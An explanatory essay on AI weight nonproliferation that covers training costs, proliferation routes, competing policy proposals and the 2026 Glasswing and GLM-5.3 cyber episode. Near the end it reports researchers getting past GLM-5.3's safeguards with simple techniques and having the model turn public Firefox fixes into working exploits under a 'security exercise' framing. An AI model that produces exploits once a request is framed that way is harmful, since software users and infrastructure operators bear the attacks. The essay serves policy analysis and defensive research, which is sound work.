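# Can Dangerous AI Model Weights Be Kept From Spreading Permanently?

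## What model weights are and how a dangerous capability spreads

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Some models are gaining skills that could help a small group carry out a mass-casualty attack, so some people in AI security want the weights of dangerous models to stay inside a few well-guarded organizations indefinitely. Others think that guarding weights can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and still others would not restrict weights at all. Much of the disagreement is about how many ways a capability can spread without anyone copying the guarded file.

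### Making a model and copying it

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs text through the model, compares its predictions with the text that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold all the model's skills, from grammar to virology, none of which the developer wrote in by hand.

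Developers count this work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, put the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. To turn such a number into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula:

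cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The chip in their calculation has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At the middle of their ranges for utilization (25%) and price ($2.25 an hour), a run of 5×10^26 FLOP needs about 560 million chip-hours and costs about $1.3 billion. This is a rough figure, and newer chips would lower it.

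The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Budgets have grown considerably since. Between July and September 2026 alone, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that includes serving customers.

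Copying a trained model's weights costs almost nothing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier (the most capable models existing at a given date). K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about four and a half bits per weight. It fits on an ordinary external hard drive and takes three and a half hours to move over a one-gigabit connection. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and a thief who takes one leaves the original in place.

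Running a trained model, which is called inference, requires hardware. The K3 file is too big for a laptop's memory and would fill about twenty data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, so each token takes little computation once the chips are in place. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, twenty chips rent for $30 to $60 an hour, which is not much of a barrier for a group with any money.

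### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers send requests to the developer's machines, usually through an API (a connection between two programs), and get answers back. Some developers also let customers retrain a model for their own purposes, still on the developer's machines. The developer can therefore refuse a request, log it, ban the customer, or tighten the safeguards later.

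An open-weight model is one that anyone may download. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world at its release, according to *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026). Users can run and retrain it on their own infrastructure, where Moonshot AI cannot see what they do. Its license requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to get a separate agreement before any commercial use. Such terms are why Moonshot AI calls the model "open weight" rather than "open source". A cloud company will respect the license, but someone planning a crime has no reason to. The developer also cannot recall the file, which is why *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes publishing weights as irreversible.

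### What the strategy would deny, and to whom

In its strict form, the strategy lets only a handful of organizations hold the weights of dangerous models, in practice the leading developers and perhaps the governments that oversee them. Everyone else could still use the models as a service, with safeguards in place. Most of the people denied the weights are harmless, but a developer cannot publish a file to harmless people only. The denial has no end date, so it has to hold for decades, even after methods have matured and training has become cheap.

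The nonproliferation strategy is meant to prevent attacks by small groups, mainly biological and cyber attacks. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner, who opposes the strategy, writes that its advocates rely on three measures: tracking advanced chips, locking down weights, and building safeguards that make a model less useful to attackers. She notes that this version of the strategy has nothing to do with staying ahead of rival great powers. Her criticism does not extend to AI systems that escape human control, a danger she thinks society has much less experience with.

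Models that anyone can download already pose a modest version of the cyber danger. Programmers often publish the code of a security repair before the update reaches users, and in that interval a skilled attacker can use that code to find the flaw it fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had done this for six releases of the Firefox browser. It produced working attacks that needed one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks are far less serious than blacking out a country, but producing them used to take a specialist.

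### Frontier targets and fixed capabilities

Toner's most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best models are at the time. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target, so it can watch whichever training runs are largest each year. These runs stay expensive, so they are few and fairly visible.

A fixed capability is a set level of skill. Toner's example is a model good enough to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Suppose the first such model costs a billion dollars to train. Ten years later, the best models will be far more capable, but a model with the original level of skill will still be enough to make smallpox. Controls on the ten best models at that point would not cover it.

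Misuse depends mostly on a fixed level of capability, because an attacker needs a model that is good enough, not the best one. Some people argue that the frontier matters more, since defenders with the newest models can beat attackers with older ones. Toner grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. It is most plausible for software, where a stronger model can find and repair holes before a weaker one exploits them, provided that someone installs the repairs. Defense looks harder in biology, where Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. Where attack is that much easier than defense, a lead at the frontier gives little protection, so the main concern is whether attackers can reach the fixed level.

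### Four ways out of custody

Custody here means that the weights are under the sole control of the organizations meant to hold them. A dangerous capability can get out of custody in four ways:

1. Theft or leak. An intruder copies the file, or an employee carries it out. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among the possible thieves, and the defenses that stop a criminal gang may do little against an intelligence service.

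2. Deliberate release. A developer publishes the weights of a model with the dangerous skill. It need not be the developer that got there first. Any company that reaches the same level can do it, for commercial reasons or on principle.

3. Independent retraining. Another group trains a model of equal ability from scratch and never goes near the guarded file. It may also pay less than the pioneer did. Most of the pioneer's computing went into finding out what works, and a follower can pick up much of that from publications and rumors, or simply from knowing that the thing is possible. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in company accounts. If followers skip the exploration, final runs should take up a larger share of their research computing than the 9.6% at OpenAI. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, a smaller Chinese company, but only 12.3% at Z.ai, and with three companies in the sample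 they call the evidence inconclusive.

4. Distillation. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model gains some of the old one's abilities. The savings can be large. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the computation. DistilBERT's makers had the teacher's weights to work with, however, and the customer of a closed service has only its answers.

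Securing the weights file protects against theft and leaks but not against the other three ways a capability spreads. A laboratory could secure its file perfectly and still see the same capability appear on a public website, because a competitor published its own model or because paying customers collected enough answers to train on. The other two pillars are needed for this reason. Stopping retraining requires control over chips or knowledge, and stopping distillation requires control over how people use the service.

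### Better methods work in both directions

Of the four, only retraining gets easier over time even if nobody steals or publishes the weights. As researchers find better model designs, training procedures and data, algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning that it takes less computation to reach a given level of ability. Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as p = f(b), where b is the computation used for training, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f is the state of the art in methods. When f improves, the same performance takes less computation, which they call the access effect, and the same computation yields higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

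For example, suppose a dangerous skill, Capability X, first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and then somebody finds a training method that is four times as efficient. Capability X now takes 2.5×10^25 FLOP, so a company that can afford only 3×10^25 could build it too. The leading laboratory, still spending 10^26, keeps its lead because it gets a model that would have taken 4×10^26 under the old method. But two developers can now produce Capability X instead of one, and after a few more improvements of the same size, a university department or a rich individual could as well. Falling hardware prices have the same effect, since each dollar buys more computation.

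A given capability will spread even if one laboratory stays ahead forever. The leaders keep pulling further ahead in the computation they use, and Epoch AI finds that the amount used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That growth does not raise the computation needed to reach an earlier level of capability, which by most estimates falls several-fold each year.

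The simple model leaves out complications that mostly favor the large laboratories. It assumes that everyone gets each new method at once. But OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 and said almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023, so methods now spread more through leaks, job changes and rediscovery. The gains from a new method may also depend on scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If that pattern holds generally, a small group training on a small budget gains less from each advance than a large laboratory does, and capabilities reach the poorest actors more slowly than the simple model implies. However, those runs were at least eight orders of magnitude smaller than a frontier run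 today, so they are weak evidence about the frontier.

Better data may matter more than either. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that most of the measured progress comes from better data, including synthetic data generated by other models. Synthetic data blurs the line between retraining and distillation, because a group that trains "from scratch" on text from a stronger model is partly doing both.

### Who holds what in late 2026

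The strongest publicly available models are closed and mostly American. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top developers, all American or American-owned: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had been out for two days and scored 323.

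That put K3.1 Pro about three months behind the closed frontier and Ergo about six. The comparison covers only models the public can use, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Even so, anyone with the hardware can now download and run a model that matches the best closed model on sale at the start of September.

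## The case for keeping dangerous weights locked up for good

Open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, so anyone who wants to keep dangerous weights from the public has little time to act. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is one of the most detailed plans for restricting access. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They liken AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and want the great powers to keep its most dangerous forms from terrorist groups and small pariah states.

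They do not claim this can work forever. People who want a permanent ban must also give a reason to think the danger will never pass. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

### Chips, secrets and safeguards

The first of the plan's three parts is compute security. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a license that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centers to check that the chips are still there, and would confirm the disposal of obsolete ones so that nobody resells them. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if it is in the wrong country. This would catch smuggling across a border, but would do little about a criminal inside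 a permitted country who rents about twenty chips, which is enough to run Kimi K3.

For the second part, information security, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to withstand well-funded terrorist groups and employees who would leak weights on principle, but they do not try to keep out the most capable states. They argue that doing so could take years and would drive away foreign talent, since at most American AI companies at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. They also think that public release may be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to build a bioweapon. They therefore propose an international red line against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Under this plan, several governments could end up holding dangerous weights, and each additional holder would add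 to the risk of a leak.

The third part, AI security, concerns models that customers use as a service. Developers would train the models to refuse weapons requests and would filter questions and answers. They would also add "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some systems have resisted tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. A patient attacker can make that many, so the researchers also want identity checks. A verified virologist would get help that an anonymous account would not, and a banned customer would need a new identity to try again.

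They expect each of these layers to have holes and count on the others to cover them. Even so, they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use". They think it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

### The argument for a ban without an end date

The case for going further runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI capabilities let a small group kill a very large number of people.
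2. Defenses cannot fully offset those capabilities, now or later.
3. Some people would use such a capability if they had it, and one of them may be enough.
4. Therefore governments must deny access for as long as the danger lasts, which may be forever.

The claim about small groups rests mainly on biology. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group could do far worse if an AI guided it through designing and dispersing a pathogen, because a pathogen, unlike a chemical, reproduces. In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Felix Choussat adds that human-level help from an AI could be enough. Nielsen (2025) likewise sees the main danger in the power that advanced AI confers and the lower barriers to dangerous technology, whether or not an AI ever escapes control.

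How far AI lowers those barriers is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some models without safeguards already beat experts on virology benchmarks. But the benchmark they cite tests answers to questions, and growing a virus also takes materials and hands-on skill. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese specialists, argues that an AI tool for designing organisms is most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, cross-border access to materials and the online spread of practical know-how. If so, governments could reduce the danger by tightening control of laboratories and materials, and might not need to lock up the model.

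Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it helps attackers and the harm can grow to a catastrophe. They consider the matter debatable when it helps attackers but the harm stays local. They put biology in the group to be limited, noting that many viruses still have no cure. Power grids and water systems belong there too, because their software can go unpatched for years or decades and an attacker needs only one vulnerability. They make an exception for software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser. The GLM-5.3 attacks on Firefox suggest that frequent updates shorten the period of danger but don't eliminate it.

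Supporters of open release reply that AI favors defenders overall. Even if attackers have the advantage today, a permanent ban is justified only if defense never catches up, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not assert. Bostrom allows that it may or may not. In his account, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy means of destruction and closes when protection becomes affordable. If no protection is possible and technology does not regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Nobody knows whether defense can catch up with engineered pathogens, so it is safer to say that dangerous weights should be locked up "indefinitely" than "forever".

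The claim that one attacker may be enough also comes from Bostrom, who calls the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Persuading or deterring some of them would help surprisingly little. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, and every order of magnitude is equally likely: one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on. With n attackers, the risk then grows with the logarithm of n, and halving their number removes only a small share of it:

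share of risk removed = log 2 ÷ log n

For n = 8,000 the answer is about 8%, in line with Bostrom's own rough figure of 5% or 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to access. If a ban still lets half of these people get the weights, it removes 8% of the risk. If it lets through only one in a thousand, eight attackers remain and it removes about 77%. So a ban has to stop nearly everyone to do much good, but once somebody posts the weights, all 8,000 people can get them.

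Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because it also assumes that denial is possible. Bostrom supports part of this case but writes, "Censorship seems to be at best a stopgap measure", because others can rediscover what a government suppresses. Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance, including surveillance close enough to stop an attack while it is being prepared. Choussat, who thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is likely correct, gives AI nonproliferation as an example of such policing. Toner expects any given level of capability to spread anyway and would use the delay to prepare. Those who want a permanent ban therefore have to explain how it could be enforced indefinitely.

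### Using a head start to keep it

Part of their answer is that the largest developers, with the most computing power, tend to reach each dangerous capability first. For a while only these developers can study it and decide how dangerous it is, and a government that wants to restrict it has to deal with only a few companies. A permanent ban would have to use this temporary monopoly to stop others from catching up.

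The strongest models could help by improving their owners' security. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest AI inspectors, which would examine a rival's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model. Human inspectors might carry away secrets, whereas an AI could be limited to that one answer. They call the idea speculative but think it could still work in the far future, when AI development may need less computing power and fewer large facilities. A lasting ban would have to work under those conditions.

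One government could also try to make its lead permanent by suppressing everyone else's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose this, and they expect rivals to sabotage or attack any project that aims at a monopoly, because a government that fears for its survival will not wait to see how the winner behaves. If they are right, a lasting ban needs the consent of at least the two leading AI powers.

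### What Washington and Beijing both stand to lose

Neither the United States nor China gains if terrorists get a weapon that neither country can deter them from using. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Cold War, when self-preservation led Washington to work with its rivals in Moscow and Beijing on weapons of mass destruction. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn–Lugar program helped secure Soviet weapons and enriched uranium. The researchers think that if the United States starts to track AI chips for the same reason, China may do so too.

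Chan opens a collection of essays from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories make the vast majority of the top models and that the most powerful computing clusters are in the same countries. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of the field. Chan proposes a crisis hotline, shared information about people who try to misuse AI, and common safety guidelines so that terrorists cannot simply pick the country with the laxer models.

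These steps are modest compared with a ban on publishing weights. Common guidelines on what a model should refuse do not help once its weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards. The Chinese contributors share the goal but object to broad restrictions. Qi warns against "broad limitations on capability diffusion", partly because they could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Zheng Lefeng advises against "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and would focus on the most catastrophic uses. Neither speaks for the Chinese government, but Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, so a ban that Beijing rejected would not cover them. A narrow red line on virologist models might be easier to agree on, since Zheng wants the two countries to agree on red lines for high-risk uses.

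The United States and China have reached few agreements on AI. Their first official dialogue on the subject, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive, according to Zheng. Later that year their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls this agreement largely symbolic but still takes it as evidence that the rivals can agree when both find a risk unacceptable.

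### Could an AI-run ban last for centuries?

Even if the two governments agreed, a ban meant to last for centuries would need an institution more durable than any that exists, because treaties lapse and governments fall. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could run such an institution. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

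Human institutions drift partly because leaders die and their successors want different things. The argument is that an AI-run institution could avoid this by storing its goals in digital minds that never age and can rule on new cases as they arise. It would keep many copies and follow the majority, so random damage to a few would change nothing. The chance of a corrupted majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Calculations can be protected in the same way, by having several machines perform each step and using the most common result in the next. For a task of w operations, the total work then grows only in proportion to w log w, which is feasible even for enormous tasks.

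The institution would also need its AI staff to stay loyal. It could test the AI systems in simulated crises, often reset them to a state it had already tested, and have other copies check their decisions. It would also have to survive its enemies, and Finnveden and colleagues assume that it has uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers set it up together. They claim only that all this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they are less sure about keeping the AI systems loyal than about storing the goal.

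None of this shows that anyone could keep a set of weights secret for that long. Error correction prevents the loss of information, but secrecy requires preventing copies, and storing more copies to guard against loss makes theft more likely. Say an institution keeps a file at three sites, and each site has a 1% chance per year of burning down and a 1% chance per year of a successful theft. If these events are independent, the chance of losing all three copies to fire in a given year is one in a million, while the chance that a thief gets at least one is about 3%.

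The paper supports the idea that a rule against building or holding dangerous models could last, provided that an institution powerful enough to enforce it already existed. Enforcement would depend on surveillance. At the 2022 prices that Finnveden and colleagues use, computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year to watch one person around the clock. They expect the price to fall a long way and doubt that everyone would need to be watched so closely. Their main uncertainty about whether the institution could fend off enemies is cybersecurity, since a hack that would be a local problem today might do worldwide damage where power is so centralized. They also warn that such an institution could lock in bad values, which would itself be a catastrophe.

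### What held back the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a less speculative precedent. Bostrom counted only nine states with the bomb in 2019, 74 years after Hiroshima, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Advocates of a lasting ban can fairly say that many people expected worse.

Secrecy deserves little of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, helped the Soviet Union test its first bomb in 1949, but Bostrom cites an estimate that it would have succeeded without them within another year or two. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a contractor to the uranium-enrichment industry. Pakistan went on to build a bomb, and Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya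 also obtained a weapon design, but it gave up its program in 2003 without having made the uranium for a single bomb.

Libya lacked the nuclear material, which is what the nonproliferation system mostly controls. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very difficult and expensive to make. Governments can watch for the plants that produce them and measure shipments before and after transit. Michael O'Hanlon, another American in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, observes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprints of these plants.

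Bostrom shows why the difficulty of getting fissile material matters by imagining a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. In reality, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. In Bostrom's imagined world, they would have little reason to stop unless Szilard explained the danger, which would spread the secret. The government might close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Foreign scientists would discover the secret independently. Bostrom expects it to get out "sooner or later – probably sooner".

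Advocates reply that chips do give AI a physical bottleneck. Few companies can make advanced chips, and inspectors can count them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, and conclude that controls on chips would substantially limit what rogue actors can do. The argument is good when applied to frontier models. A training run on tens of thousands of chips needs a large data center, and the researchers think satellites can easily spot an undeclared one.

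The argument is weaker for a fixed capability. Models trained with more computation tend to be better, but that does not mean a given skill will always require the same amount. Physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas better methods keep reducing the computation a given skill needs. Bostrom would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a way to enrich uranium, because any method that uses less energy or a smaller plant makes a bomb easier to build. In AI, the corresponding research is most of what the industry does. A thief does not have to wait for this research, because he only has to run the model. Inspectors would have to track clusters of twenty chips as well as giant data centers for decades.

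## The case for delaying the spread and preparing for it

Writing in 2025, Toner accepts most of the case for nonproliferation, rejecting only the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. Tracking every cluster of twenty chips would mean inspecting many ordinary businesses, and she expects the burden to grow every year.

### Why denial gets harder every year

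Toner argues that because the cost of a given level of AI capability falls over time, a government that at first has only a few companies to watch will later have to watch universities, then small firms, then private individuals. The surveillance becomes more invasive every year and also less effective, because there are more people to miss.

She imagines that advances in technology steadily reduce both the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb and the enrichment it requires. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and enrichment plants, roughly as they do now. Later they would have to track smaller and smaller amounts. Eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

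In Bostrom's version of this story, an easily made bomb becomes possible all at once, whereas in Toner's, controls work well for years and then gradually fail. She sees AI the same way. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. In 2025, Epoch AI put the interval at a year or less.

Toner's objection about lost freedom will not persuade everyone, because someone who shares Bostrom's fears might accept extensive surveillance to prevent the end of civilization. Her claim that a ban would stop working is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that costs will keep falling until small groups can afford to train a model with the dangerous skill. If progress stalled while training still cost $100 million, a ban on training could last much longer.

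### What Toner would do instead

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. She is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

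Toner would lengthen the buffer in two ways. To delay the day when everyone has the capability, she supports the current practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. She also wants to see the danger coming sooner. Some AI companies run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

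She does not promise that this will work. A new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, and infrastructure operators might find it extremely hard to change their practices. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil and AI systems that escape control, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

Toner also finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something close to her plan. They expect AI to advance so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly, and would be content to delay open releases by a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to use the time to strengthen defenses, though Toner reads their plan as calling for indefinite restrictions.

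### Reducing the harm from a capability that has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on weights act on the second stage, the spread. Preparation falls under what the paper calls adaptation, which means reducing the expected damage while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

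One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Take a power grid:

- Avoidance makes the attack less likely to happen. Governments can agree to pursue cyberterrorists across borders, and get better at spotting intruders before they do damage.
- Defense makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed. Utilities can use AI to find and repair holes in their software, and warn each other about attacks.
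- Remedy limits the damage after the lights go out. Hospitals can install backup power, and cities can practice restarting the grid.

In rough terms,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

Halving all three cuts the expected harm to an eighth, even though no single measure is very good. That would be a big improvement for most cyberattacks, but it is less reassuring for attacks that could end civilization. On Bostrom's assumptions, reducing 8,000 attackers to the equivalent of 1,000 removes only about 23% of the risk (log 8 ÷ log 8,000). Partial measures reduce this risk only modestly, whether they restrict access or strengthen defenses. A vaccine that stops a pathogen altogether would reduce it far more, because it would work against every attacker who uses that pathogen.

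Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. They admit this can be slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood. AI might do some irreversible damage before the first cycle is complete. Partly for that reason, they present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and they still recommend that companies release their strongest models in stages.

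### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic deliberately created an adaptation buffer. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. On April 7 it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave the model to defenders first. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

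Organizations that could repair their own code got the best results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic reported in an update that the partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws by May 22.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic estimated in the same update that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It was still early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

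The backlog then grew. By November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 as fixed, just 15 of them since early September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). That count is too low. Cornelißen checked it against the dashboard in *Glasswing* (2026) and found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, which is still only about 12%. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products, so nobody outside can measure the full benefit.

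Some of the unrepaired findings don't matter. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic did not have enough people to sort real flaws from false alarms. By October 8 it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

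VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could credit to Anthropic. It took this as a sign that the danger was overblown, but we would also expect few exploited vulnerabilities if defenders had fixed the flaws in time.

The head start lasted between four and five months. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Epoch AI later tested on Firefox. In one comparison reported by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the UK's AI Security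 Institute estimated a similar lag of four to seven months for open-weight models' cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The head start may also have been smaller than Anthropic implied. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). But Anthropic's May update cites AISI's report that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks. Public models could already find many flaws, so the head start was mainly in finding the hardest ones and exploiting them.

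By October 6, more than a month after the buffer ended with the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, a point Blanco credits to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. This is mildly reassuring, but a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer.

### How quickly attackers can use a published fix

Fixing a flaw can reveal it, as the GLM-5.3 attacks on Firefox showed. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update (Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026)). But the repaired code becomes public before the update ships, and Epoch AI's researchers call the time between the two the patch gap.

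In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. They used the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. For each version, they gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the release date, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. They told the model to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and gave it no further help. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page.

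GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. It abandoned approaches that failed and diagnosed its own crashes. No provider's safeguards intervened. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, which a real attacker could do too.

The figure of about $1,000 per version is only part of the cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in its October 27 release, so similar attacks should now be harder. Attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. The researchers do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight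 model might succeed.

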